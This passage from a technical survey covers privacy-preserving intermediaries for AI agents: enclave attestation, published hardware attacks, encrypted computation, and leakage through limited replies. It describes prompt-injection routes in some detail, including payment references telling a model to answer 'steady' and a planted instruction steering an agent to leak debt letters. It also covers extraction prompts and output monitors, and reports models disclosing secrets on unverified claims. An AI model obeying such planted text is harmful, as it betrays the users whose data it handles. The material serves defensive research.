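An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops. To keep data, it has to store an encrypted copy on the host's disk. The host can't read or change the copy, but can replace it with an older one.

Suppose the tenant allows the agency one income check, and the enclave records that the agency has used it. If the host restores a copy of the enclave's saved data from before the check and restarts the enclave, the enclave permits a second check. Restoring an old copy can also bring back a permission the tenant has withdrawn, or reset a limit on how many questions the agency may ask. Checking the copy's encryption or signature doesn't reveal that it is out of date, because the copy is genuine.

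AEGIS avoids the problem by storing nothing between requests. An enclave that has to keep data between requests can use a counter that the host cannot turn back. The income checker could also use SUDP's one-time approval tokens and keep them only in memory. A restart would invalidate the old tokens, so the tenant would have to approve the check again.

### Builds that nobody can check

A measurement is a string of characters that is useful only if someone can connect it to source code that people have read. That can be hard because many build tools insert details such as the time or a folder name, so the same source produces a different program each time. An outsider who rebuilds the program and gets a different measurement can't tell whether a timestamp or a backdoor caused the difference.

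AEGIS has a reproducible build, so anyone who uses the same source and tools gets the same measurement. The operator must also publish each version in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The user's software rejects any version missing from the log, so the operator can't secretly give one customer a special version.

Few tenants will rebuild a program to check it before they apply for a flat. Xie and colleagues let users accept any new version signed with a key they already trust, but this means trusting the signer again. LiteLLM's malicious October release had a genuine signature, and a public log would have recorded the release but not blocked it.

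### Attacks with access to the server

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before writing it to the memory modules. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces several recent attacks to a weakness in this encryption. On current servers, the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form under the same key. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot to watch the traffic between processor and memory. The attacker can then recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

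Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They used it to extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on from machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. The key let them sign attestations for programs running outside any enclave. They also got unprotected programs through Nvidia's attestation by presenting an attestation from another computer.

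A stolen key of this kind endangers even tenants whose own provider guards its servers well. An attacker could buy a machine, extract its key, and use it to impersonate the income checker. The genuine signature and approved measurement would pass the phone's checks, and the phone would send the attacker the key to the bank records.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of a freshness check. Their $159 interposer makes the memory discard a write, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were new. The stale-copy problem therefore also occurs in working memory, so even an enclave that stores nothing on disk is vulnerable. On Intel servers, the researchers switched on debugging in another customer's virtual machine, copied its memory and then restored the setting. The victim's attestation never changed, so the check in step 4 would not have revealed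 the attack.

Two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on older memory. KU Leuven reports that the Battering RAM interposer cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. WireTap could expose confidential transactions on blockchain networks that rely on Intel's enclaves (The Hacker News, 2025).

Intel and AMD reply that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel cites a 2021 document stating this limit and advises customers to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. AMD rules out a fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. Someone could also tamper with the hardware during delivery,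 or a government could demand access.

Although the companies disclosed the limit, it undermines the main reason a tenant might want an enclave. The enclave still protects against a remote administrator, but the tenant has to trust anyone who can open the server.

A repair would need new hardware, because Intel has said that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. The older SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers. For now, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors in known locations. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that organisations vouch for machines.

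### Attacks by a dishonest host

Other attacks don't require visiting the data centre. They expose a more direct failure, because AMD and Intel do promise protection against a dishonest host.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD servers, both made public in November. In Mior, researchers at ETH Zurich interfered with the server's start-up so that part of the table recording who owns each piece of memory stayed empty. They could then switch on debugging in a protected virtual machine and read its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor they tested. They also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, though it also requires an attached device such as a graphics card.

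*SKYFALL* describes an attack of the same name that reads data a virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but they had altered the test machine to pause at the right moment. A real attacker would need another technique to pause it then.

Mior's predecessor, Fabricked, exploited firmware that could skip the step that locks the server's memory routing, according to Tom's Hardware. Mior is a separate flaw, and fixing Fabricked did not prevent it. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports another attack, in which a single faulty signature was enough to reveal a private key.

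*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret seed that an older AMD processor, EPYC Milan, uses to derive its attestation keys. Those keys depend on the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed could make a server with outdated firmware appear up to date. A phone that requires the latest firmware would then accept that server.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) shows how the host of an Intel server can infer secrets from the way a program uses memory, and it leaves the defence to the program's developers. For instance, an income checker that does extra work for each salary payment might reveal how many payments there are.

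| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Physical | Access to protected memory | Outside the promised protection |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Physical | Secrets from Intel enclaves, including attestation keys | Outside the promised protection |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Outside the promised protection |
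| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host | Control of code in an AMD virtual machine; private keys | Updates from July 2025 |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | Memory contents and forged attestations on AMD | Firmware updates |
| TDXRay (April 2026) | Control of the host | Data inferred from memory use on Intel | Advice to programmers |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access, plus control of the host | Memory contents and forged attestations on Intel; less on AMD | Outside the promised protection |
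| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the host and its firmware, plus a device | Memory contents and forged attestations on AMD | Firmware from August; full update for server makers due in December |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the host | Processor contents and a disk key on AMD | Processor update from August; full update for server makers due in November |

AMD's fixes reach customers through the companies that make the servers, so some machines will stay vulnerable after a fix exists. New flaws keep appearing, so anyone who uses an enclave should expect to replace keys and install updates several times a year.

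### When an enclave is worth the cost

Compared with a broker on a separate machine, an enclave also protects against the people who run the machine and lets outsiders check which program is running. The AEGIS measurements show that processing time is rarely a reason to avoid one. The main drawback is the work of keeping the program small and its builds reproducible, approving each new version, installing firmware updates and checking where the server is.

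If the bank itself offers the income check, it doesn't need an enclave to keep the records private, because it already has them. An ordinary broker at the bank wouldn't expose the tenant's data to anyone new, and the tenant wouldn't have to give a bank login to another company.

The case for an enclave is strongest when a company holds the bank logins of thousands of tenants on rented servers. But the tenants' phones must check the attestation and accept only servers in a data centre with good physical security. Without those checks, the company would be paying for hardware protection while tenants still had to trust its claims about what the servers run.

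An attestation from an enclave on the tenant's own computer would be poor evidence for the letting agency. A tenant who wanted to fake an income would have unlimited physical access to the machine, and the published attacks show that someone with such access can forge an attestation cheaply.

For a small service with a trusted operator, money is better spent on protection against a hijacked agent, such as a separate machine, a short program and a fixed list of replies. An enclave becomes worthwhile when the tenant has no good reason to trust the operator and the data is valuable enough to make the host worth attacking.

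## Can an AI model inside the intermediary do the private computation?

Some questions about private data need judgement. Suppose the tenant is a freelance translator who received 5,200 euros in March, 1,900 in April and 4,400 in May. An ordinary program can calculate the average, about 3,830 euros a month, but the agency also wants to know whether the income is steady. That depends on whether the payments came from regular clients and whether one of them was a loan from a relative. Nobody can write complete rules for this, but a language model can read the payment references and make a judgement. If the model runs inside the intermediary, the tenant's agent still sees only "steady" or "not steady".

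*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Software in an enclave logs in to the user's accounts, fetches the records and gives them to a language model, and the enclave signs the model's answer. In one sample request, the model has to determine a person's main type of income and whether it has been stable for 12 months. The sample answer, "Employment, stable", comes with a sentence of evidence mentioning regular deposits from a single payer over 14 months. The letting agency doesn't need that sentence, so the intermediary should also restrict what the model's answer can include.

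### Agreeing on the model and its answers

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a Trusted Capable Model Environment, in which people who don't trust one another send their private data to a model that acts as their trusted third party. They agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, the inputs the model may receive and the outputs it may return. The environment has to enforce these choices, let everyone verify them and keep no memory of the data, and the model has to be good enough at the task.

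Their first example is the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on:

- a model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- a prompt that tells it to say "first" if A is bigger than B, and "second" otherwise
- an input limit: A and B must be 32-bit integers
- an output limit: the only permitted answers are "first" and "second".

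Say that A is 3,000,000 and B is 2,000,000. Each person sends their number to the environment, which checks that both are integers and puts them into the prompt. The model answers "first". The environment confirms that this word is on the list, releases it and erases everything else. The poorer person learns that the other has more than 2,000,000, but not how much more. The answer would be "second" if their fortunes were equal, so that answer means only that B is at least as large as A.

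The input limit stops either person from inserting an instruction, because an integer can't contain a sentence such as "always answer first". The output limit stops the model from repeating the numbers. Neither limit catches mistakes, so if the model wrongly answers "second", the environment still releases the answer because that word is on the list.

Shumailov and colleagues admit that a model is an unlikely choice for this puzzle, which cryptography solves easily. They propose using models for less structured questions, such as whether a business tenant has badly damaged a landlord's premises. The model would look at each day's camera recordings and could report only severe damage, so the landlord would never watch the tenant at work.

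In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, had to check whether someone had coloured the points of a network in three colours so that no two connected points matched. It judged only 35 per cent of the cases correctly and recognised 14 per cent of the valid colourings. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it numbered the colours 1 to 3 but gave an example that included 0. The model succeeded more often at writing a correct program to do the check. Newer models are far more capable, but for an exact question like this, a short program still needs less computation and gives the same answer every time.

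### What cryptography can do instead

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another or to an intermediary. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both target. Each company writes its list as ones and zeros. One company turns the calculation into a circuit of simple logical steps and encrypts the table of results for every step. The other company obtains the keys that match its list without revealing which keys it took. It then works through the circuit, but sees only encrypted values until the first company supplies the key to the final count.

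Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data without decrypting it. The tenant could encrypt twelve monthly income figures, and the server could add them up without being able to read them. Only someone with the decryption key could read the total.

Neither method requires trusting an enclave's hardware. Both rely on mathematical problems with no known efficient solution, and multi-party protocols often also assume that certain parties won't collude. Some protocols protect only against participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should.

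Computing a sum or a comparison this way adds modest overhead, but running a language model adds much more. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, a system called PUMA takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. That wait might be acceptable for a one-word answer, but a model that first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost three and a half days.

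*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites similar figures for other systems. One, which uses homomorphic encryption, takes about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. Another, which uses multi-party computation, exchanges about 285 gigabytes of data. Researchers keep reducing the time and data required, but *FuseFSS* (2026), which uses two servers with a modern graphics processor each, still includes BERT-large at 128 tokens among its tests.

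| Method | What the parties must trust | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party computation | The mathematics and, often, that certain parties won't collude | Low for small calculations, very high for language models | Sums, comparisons and exact matches |
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics and whoever holds the decryption key | Moderate for sums, very high for language models | Calculations on encrypted records |
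| Ordinary program in an enclave | The hardware and the program | Close to normal speed | Anything a programmer can specify exactly |
| AI model in an enclave | The hardware, the surrounding software and the model's judgement | Close to the model's normal speed, plus any checks on its answers | Questions about free text, images or mixed records |

### AgentCrypt: the agent chooses and the tool encrypts

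An AI agent can also choose a calculation without seeing the data. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, describe a system with four levels of privacy:

- Level 1 has no protection, which is enough for things like public product information.
- At Level 2, a tool encrypts every item it retrieves, and only people whose role permits it can decrypt the item.
- At Level 3, the tool can also calculate a result, such as an average salary. Only people who may see every item in the calculation can decrypt it.
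- At Level 4, the data stay encrypted during the calculation, through homomorphic encryption.

The tool does the encrypting, so a confused or hijacked agent can't skip it. Karthikeyan and colleagues explicitly put privacy above correctness. In their Level 4 tests with GPT-4o, the agent made the right choices in at least 85 per cent of scenarios. It picked the wrong database in 5.5 per cent and the wrong operation in 4 per cent, sometimes returning a sum when the user asked for a median. It picked the wrong rows or columns in 1.4 per cent, and another 3.5 per cent failed with an error.

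The researchers report that privacy held in every case, but a wrong choice by the agent can still reveal more than anyone intended. In one example, the agent should have averaged a whole column but used only the row of the person named in the question. The average of one row is that person's own figure, and Level 4 encrypts such results for whoever asked. Requiring a minimum number of rows would prevent this.

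AgentCrypt needs someone to label the private data first, and it supports only a few operations, such as sums, minimums and percentiles. It could calculate the translator's average income, but not decide whether the income is steady.

### A working Trusted Model Environment

Duddu and He built what they call the first working system for private questions of this kind, in September 2026. Their Trusted Model Environment runs a language model in an enclave and has to meet six requirements:

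1. Effective: it performs the task correctly.
2. Confidential: it hides the computation and keeps sensitive inputs out of the answers.
3. Utility-preserving: the model keeps its general abilities.
4. Verifiable: the parties get evidence of what ran.
5. Efficient: it adds little to the cost of running the model.
6. Scalable: it can serve several parties.

The model answers in free text, so a list of permitted replies can't stop it from revealing private data. The researchers first train it to withhold sensitive details while an algorithm alters its internal activations to push it towards disclosing them. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

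A second model, the monitor, then checks every answer. If it finds a leak, a third step rewrites the answer without the private details. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak. Every answer also takes the same number of tokens to generate, so the generation time doesn't reveal the answer's length.

The enclave signs hashes of the model, the private input and the answer, so a verifier can check that the three belong together without seeing the input. When several parties submit questions at once, a single hardware attestation covers all the questions.

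Duddu and He tested three uses: answering questions about one party's document, finding categories shared by several private collections, and searching a private database. The table shows how often answers about documents revealed sensitive details, including in paraphrase. The attacks used prompts designed to extract the details, and the indirect requests asked the model to describe or spell them out.

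| Model | Attacks: original model | Attacks: after training | Attacks: full system | Indirect requests: original model | Indirect requests: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 12% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

An enclave alone gives little protection against a clever question, because the model will often put the secret in its answer. The full system greatly reduced these leaks, with a small loss in answer quality. Ministral's score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.637 to 0.624. The loss was larger in the test on private collections, where Gemma's score fell from 0.778 to 0.638.

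The leakage figures are probably too low. The tests counted only leaks of details that software had marked as sensitive in advance. The judge that looked for paraphrased leaks was also another copy of the monitor's model, Qwen3-8B, so it may have missed the same leaks as the monitor. A search for the exact words avoids this second problem, and it also found low rates, at most 5 per cent in the document test.

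Most of the delay comes from checking the answers. The model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. Attestation added less than 0.2 per cent. Database searches are slow because the system reads every record in a fixed order. Otherwise, an observer who saw which records it opened could work out what the question was about. Duddu and He consider this impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

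The tenant's check could do without the monitor and the rewriting, because its only permitted answers are "steady" and "not steady".

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Sometimes the model is one of the secrets. In a double-blind evaluation, an outside body tests a company's AI model without the company handing over the model or seeing the test questions. The questions are kept private because they could otherwise end up in the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores.

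*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite run in an enclave. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) kept them encrypted. One party starts the enclave, and both verify it before uploading anything. Each side then reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. The results go to the recipients the parties agreed on.

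The code may also contain trade secrets, so a party can hide parts of it, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In practice, Google's engineers could not remove all the proprietary functions from the software that runs Gemini, so AVERI could not inspect all of the software or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google also supplied the cloud servers and the service that signed the attestation. The protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against a user, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to trust Google more than the full design would require.

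### Negotiating over a secret

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it to the buyer, who can then use it without paying. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the inventor's AI agent instead reveal the idea to the buyer's AI agent inside an enclave, where the two negotiate. The enclave releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree on a price, and deletes everything if they don't.

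A zero-knowledge proof could show that certain facts about the invention are true without revealing anything else, but the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. In the researchers' example, someone who learns only that a thing can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant.

Suppose an invention is worth ω = 1,000,000 euros to the buyer, and the inventor could earn 400,000 from it alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and earns 400,000, and the buyer gets nothing. In the enclave, the agents split the extra 600,000 equally. If α is the share of the value that the inventor could earn alone, the price is:

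P = ω(1 + α)/2

Here α is 0.4, so the buyer pays 700,000 and gains 300,000. Both are better off, and the inventor does best by disclosing everything.

This holds only if breaking into the enclave doesn't pay. The inventor can split the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability p of discovery and a provider who is caught pays a penalty C, the secret is safe up to a value of:

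Φ = k·C·(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k

With three providers and a penalty of a million euros, the limit is about 2.9 million euros if the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, and about 187,000 euros if it is 2 per cent. Some of the hardware attacks published since then leave the victim's attestation unchanged, so the lower limit may be more realistic.

The agents can also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues give the buyer's agent a maximum budget and let the inventor's agent refuse low offers. In their model, these limits keep the arrangement worthwhile for both sides even when the agents make fairly large random errors.

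### Do agents respond to evidence of safety?

An inventor's agent should disclose everything only if the enclave is genuine. But a language model can't inspect the hardware it runs on, so it has to rely on the information in its context. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to such information in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Each model played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question about ten different inventions.

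The researchers tested the model in four situations. In the prompt, they told it whether it was in an enclave. In two situations, the model could also call a tool that reported whether attestation had succeeded or failed. The researchers ran each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs, and another model scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| Model | Not in an enclave | Told it is in an enclave | Attestation succeeded | Attestation failed |
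|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

A failed attestation made all ten models disclose less than they did with the claim alone. A successful one made seven models disclose more and three disclose less. The experiment does not explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed so much less when attestation succeeded.

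More worryingly, models disclosed 47 per cent more on average when the prompt merely said that they were in an enclave, a claim an attacker could also make. None of the models was in an enclave, and the attestation results were invented, but this matters little here because a model would receive the same text either way. A bigger problem is that disclosure may not be a good measure of how safe a model judges its surroundings to be, since a model might hold back for other reasons.

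Having ordinary software verify the enclave and give the agent the secret only if the check succeeds, as the tenant's phone does with the key to the bank records, would be safer than leaving this decision to the agent. An agent that believed a false claim would then have no secret to give away, though one that is too cautious may still lose a deal.

### When the model is wrong or the data mislead it

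Limiting the output does not prevent wrong answers, so the model's accuracy matters. Breckenridge and colleagues tested eight open models on shopping records. Llama-3.1-8B, the best at simple lookups, found the highest price among 50 purchases only 83 per cent of the time. The best model at estimating a person's income from their purchases was off by an average of 1.63 brackets out of six.

Larger models would do better than these small ones, but some questions have no agreed correct answer. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used people's purchases to rate their expertise in electronics on a ten-point scale, the ratings differed by one or two points. Whether someone has a "steady income" is open to similar disagreement.

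The person who wants the answer can also influence the data. Breckenridge and colleagues simulated a shopper who buys a few extra items to distort their expertise score, adding real products to histories of 20 purchases worth $550 on average. Without an attack, the model's score was 0.45 points away from the nearest of the three larger models' ratings. The gap grew to 1.24 points with $20 of extra purchases and to 1.75 with $100. The researchers used a fairly simple search to choose these purchases and expect better attacks to distort the score more.

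The tenant's bank records would be easier to manipulate, because anyone who sends a bank transfer can choose its reference, while a shopper can't rewrite a shop's product names. A friend could send the tenant one euro with the reference "monthly retainer, regular client", or with an instruction to the model to answer "steady". When the researchers let the attacker insert any text, the attacker could move the score as far as they wanted at no cost. The bank records would still be genuine, the attestation valid, and "steady" a permitted answer.

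The parties can fully verify a model only if its weights are public, but public weights make this kind of attack harder to prevent. Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker can then practise on an identical copy. The tenant could test payment references on a copy until one worked.

Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using a larger model, combining several models, or ignoring recent transactions so that an attacker has to plan ahead. They already discard purchases under $10, which would remove the friend's one-euro payment. Asking the model for its reasons could expose some manipulation but would reveal more of the private data.

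Giving the model less to decide would also help. An ordinary program could add up the payments from each sender, and the model could label each sender as a client, a relative or something else. The program would then apply an agreed rule to the totals, such as requiring at least three clients who paid in nine of the past twelve months. A misleading payment reference could still cause the model to mislabel one sender, but it could no longer determine the whole answer. The agency should still treat the result as an opinion, as it would an accountant's letter.

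## How much do limited outputs reveal?

Even a correct one-word answer gives the agent some information about the tenant's records. The amount depends on how many different replies the intermediary can give, how often the agent can ask, and who chooses the questions.

### Counting the possible replies

Suppose an intermediary has m possible replies and an agent calls it k times. The agent sees one of at most m^k sequences of replies, because there are m possibilities for each call. It can base each question on the earlier answers, but this adds no sequences, since the same earlier answers lead to the same next question. If the agent also makes random choices, the limit holds for each set of choices. On average, the replies therefore reveal at most:

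log₂(m^k) = k·log₂(m) bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the agent knows only that the tenant's monthly income is a whole number of euros from 0 to 16,383, and that every amount is equally likely. Real incomes are less evenly spread, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. There are 16,384 (2¹⁴) possible amounts, so learning the exact income means learning 14 bits.

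A check at 3,600 euros has two possible results. Of the 16,384 amounts, 12,784 meet the condition, so the probability p of "condition met" is about 0.78. On average the result reveals:

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.76 bits

A tenant who fails the check reveals more than one who passes, which the average doesn't show. "Condition not met" reveals 2.19 bits and leaves 3,600 possible incomes, while "condition met" reveals only 0.36 bits and leaves 12,784. A low average also doesn't protect someone whose data are unusual. With a threshold of 16,383 euros, the average falls to about a thousandth of a bit, but the one tenant in 16,384 who passes reveals their exact income.

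### Finding the exact income in 14 questions

Repeating the 3,600-euro check on the same records reveals nothing new. But an agent that can choose the threshold each time can halve the range with every question. If the tenant earns 3,900 euros, it starts with 8,192 (not met), 4,096 (not met) and 2,048 (met), and continues like this:

| Questions answered | Possible incomes | Amounts left |
|---|---|---|
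| 0 | 0 to 16,383 | 16,384 |
| 1 | 0 to 8,191 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 2,048 to 4,095 | 2,048 |
| 6 | 3,840 to 4,095 | 256 |
| 10 | 3,888 to 3,903 | 16 |
| 14 | 3,900 | 1 |

All 14 replies are on the list of permitted replies, so a check that looks at each reply separately would let them through.

More informative replies shorten such a search. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports a similar pattern in attacks on language models, where the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals.

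### Failure codes and response times

Eight failure codes can reveal up to three bits about the tenant's income per call, but only if the codes depend on the income. Finding the income could then take five calls instead of 14. "Records unavailable" reveals nothing about the tenant's finances when it only means that the bank is offline. "Account overdrawn", "joint account" and "irregular salary" each disclose a fact the agency did not ask for.

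Differences in response time increase the number of distinguishable replies. If the agent can tell four delays apart for each of the eight codes, there are 32 combinations, which can carry five bits. These differences can be accidental. For example, a checker that adds up salary payments and stops at 3,600 euros may finish sooner for a tenant with a few large payments than for one with many small ones. Getting no reply is also a distinguishable outcome.

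A count of what leaks has to include everything an attacker can observe. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the private data an agent uses internally and the data an attacker can recover from outside. Besides the agent's final answer, an attacker may see the details of a tool call, the tool's output or a copy of the input that the tool sends back. The paper's tests show that searching only for exact copies of private data misses leaks that an attacker could use.

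### Two older examples of revealing errors

Login pages have long had this problem. If a website replies "unknown user" to one attempt and "wrong password" to another, anyone can find out who has an account. The time it takes to refuse a password can reveal even more. There are about 209 billion possible passwords made of eight lowercase letters. But if the website compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one, an attacker who can measure the delay can work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

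Padding oracles are a similar weakness in encrypted messages. Some encryption methods work on fixed-size blocks, so the sender fills the last block with padding in a set pattern. A vulnerable server returns a distinct error if a decrypted message has the wrong padding. An attacker who has intercepted a message can alter it one byte at a time, send each version to the server and work out the original text from the errors, without the key. Each byte takes at most about 256 attempts.

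Giving every failure the same error message did not always solve the problem, because some servers took slightly longer to respond when the padding was correct. A better fix is for the server to check, before decrypting a message, that nobody has altered it.

In both cases the attacker chooses the inputs, and so can recover the whole secret from errors that each reveal at most one bit.

### Who may choose the question

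Information-flow security researchers, who study how data can move through a program, have developed two rules for deliberately releasing data. Both explain why an untrusted agent must not choose the threshold.

Delimited release requires the programmer to state in advance which expressions the program may reveal. If two sets of private data give the same values for those expressions, an observer must not be able to tell the two sets apart. For example, if the permitted expression is "income is at least 3,600 euros", the program must return identical replies, including any failure codes, for a tenant who earns 3,900 and one who earns 9,000. The rule also fixes what "income" means, so that an agent can't replace it with the number of payments to a clinic and learn about the tenant's health through a permitted comparison.

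Robust declassification requires that an attacker who can interfere with the program learn no more than one who only watches. At a threshold of 3,600 euros, someone watching can't distinguish the tenant who earns 3,900 from the one who earns 9,000. If a hijacked agent can change the threshold to 5,000, it can tell the two tenants apart, so the design violates this requirement.

The agent may still suggest a threshold if someone trusted approves it. Information-flow researchers call this approval "endorsement". *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses endorsement to protect an agent's long-term memory from planted text. It treats an untrusted value as trusted only after the user, or a model acting as verifier, has seen and confirmed that exact value.

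PerMIT's approvals would be too broad for the income check because they cover a value and a tool but not the purpose or the other details of the call. A tenant who has approved 3,600 euros for one agency and 5,000 for another has approved both numbers for the same tool, and a hijacked agent could swap the two. So the tenant's approval must cover the whole request, as it does in SUDP.

### Making each reply less revealing

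The simplest defence is to allow only one fixed question. If agencies want some choice, the intermediary can offer a short list of thresholds, such as 2,400, 3,600, 4,800 and 6,000 euros. An agent that tries all four learns only which of five ranges the income falls in. With the even spread assumed above, this reveals about 1.65 bits on average, however often the agent asks.

Failure codes can be coarser too. The intermediary could replace both "overdrawn" and "irregular salary" with "check not completed", which hides the difference between them. But if it returns that code only when something is wrong with the tenant's finances, the code still reveals a problem. The code should therefore also cover causes unrelated to the tenant, such as a bank outage, and those causes have to occur often enough to be a believable explanation.

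To hide differences in processing time, the intermediary can send every reply after the same delay, say five seconds. The delay has to be longer than almost any check takes, because a late reply would reveal that the records took unusually long to process. This makes simple checks as slow as complicated ones.

Noise means changing some answers at random. If the intermediary reversed one answer in four, a single check would reveal about 0.13 bits instead of 0.76. But an agent that asked the same question 25 times and took the majority answer would be wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to decide once whether to reverse the answer, then give the same answer every time. Even then, the letting agency would have little use for a signed result that is wrong a quarter of the time. Noise is better suited to statistics about many people, where small errors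 matter less.

### PerMIT's fixed replies

PerMIT shows how to make replies independent of hidden content. A separate model with no tools reads the untrusted memory, and the main agent gets an opaque reference to what that model finds. Apart from already trusted text, the main agent can receive only a fixed acknowledgement, a reference, a fixed failure message or the user's decision to accept or reject something.

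The agent gets the same kind of reference whether the search finds something, finds nothing or fails. The reference's number depends only on how many operations the agent has requested, so gaps in the numbering can't reveal how many items are in memory. For the same reason, a group of results gets one reference regardless of its size. If the agent later tries to use an empty reference, the refusal looks the same as a refusal by the user.

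An intermediary that holds bank records could reply in the same way. A search for payslips would return a reference whether or not the tenant had any, and the agent could pass it to the income check without learning whether the search had found anything. But if it had found nothing, the agent couldn't tell and might carry on with a plan that had already failed.

Jiang and colleagues proved PerMIT's main single-user guarantees with the proof checker Lean. The proofs cover integrity, meaning that planted text can steer the agent only through what PerMIT displays for confirmation and the decisions made there. They do not cover whether private data stay secret, timing, or whether an operation finishes. An intermediary that copied PerMIT's fixed replies would still need its own confidentiality analysis and protection against timing leaks.

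### Treating a refusal as private data

GAAP, which tracks private data through an agent's plan, lets the agent continue after a refusal but treats the refusal as private. Suppose a tenant has forbidden the agent to share letters from debt collectors. A planted instruction tells the agent to look for such a letter, email any it finds to the letting agency, and then post "done" on a public web page unless the email is blocked. If a letter exists, an ordinary system blocks the email and the post never appears, so the attacker learns that the tenant has debts without seeing the letter.

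In GAAP, the blocked call returns an error with the same privacy label as the letter. Posting on the web page depends on that error, so GAAP checks whether the tenant allows information about the letter to go there. The plan continues, and an outsider can't use the refusal as a signal.

This protection extends to everything the agent does as a result of the refusal, so the user may have to answer more questions. Stanley and colleagues did not measure these extra questions separately, but they found that when the user's decisions were not remembered, the average rose from 1.5 to 3.8 questions per task, and the most demanding task needed 57 questions instead of 7.

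Timing can still reveal information. GAAP pauses while the user decides, and a service that receives calls before and after the pause might notice the gap.

### SecureClaw's Theorem 3

SecureClaw gives the agent short summaries of private records, and a summary can have so many possible values that counting the possible replies isn't useful. Ma and Schmid therefore ask whether the agent could tell if the private record were different.

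Their Theorem 3 imagines an attacker who chooses two versions of every record the agent will read. A hidden coin toss decides whether the agent gets summaries of all the first versions or all the second. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "second" when that is correct and how often they guess it when it is wrong. An advantage of 0 means that the summaries don't help, and 1 means that the attacker is always right. The theorem limits the advantage to:

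Σ Δᵢ + 2(q·N/2^κ + ε)

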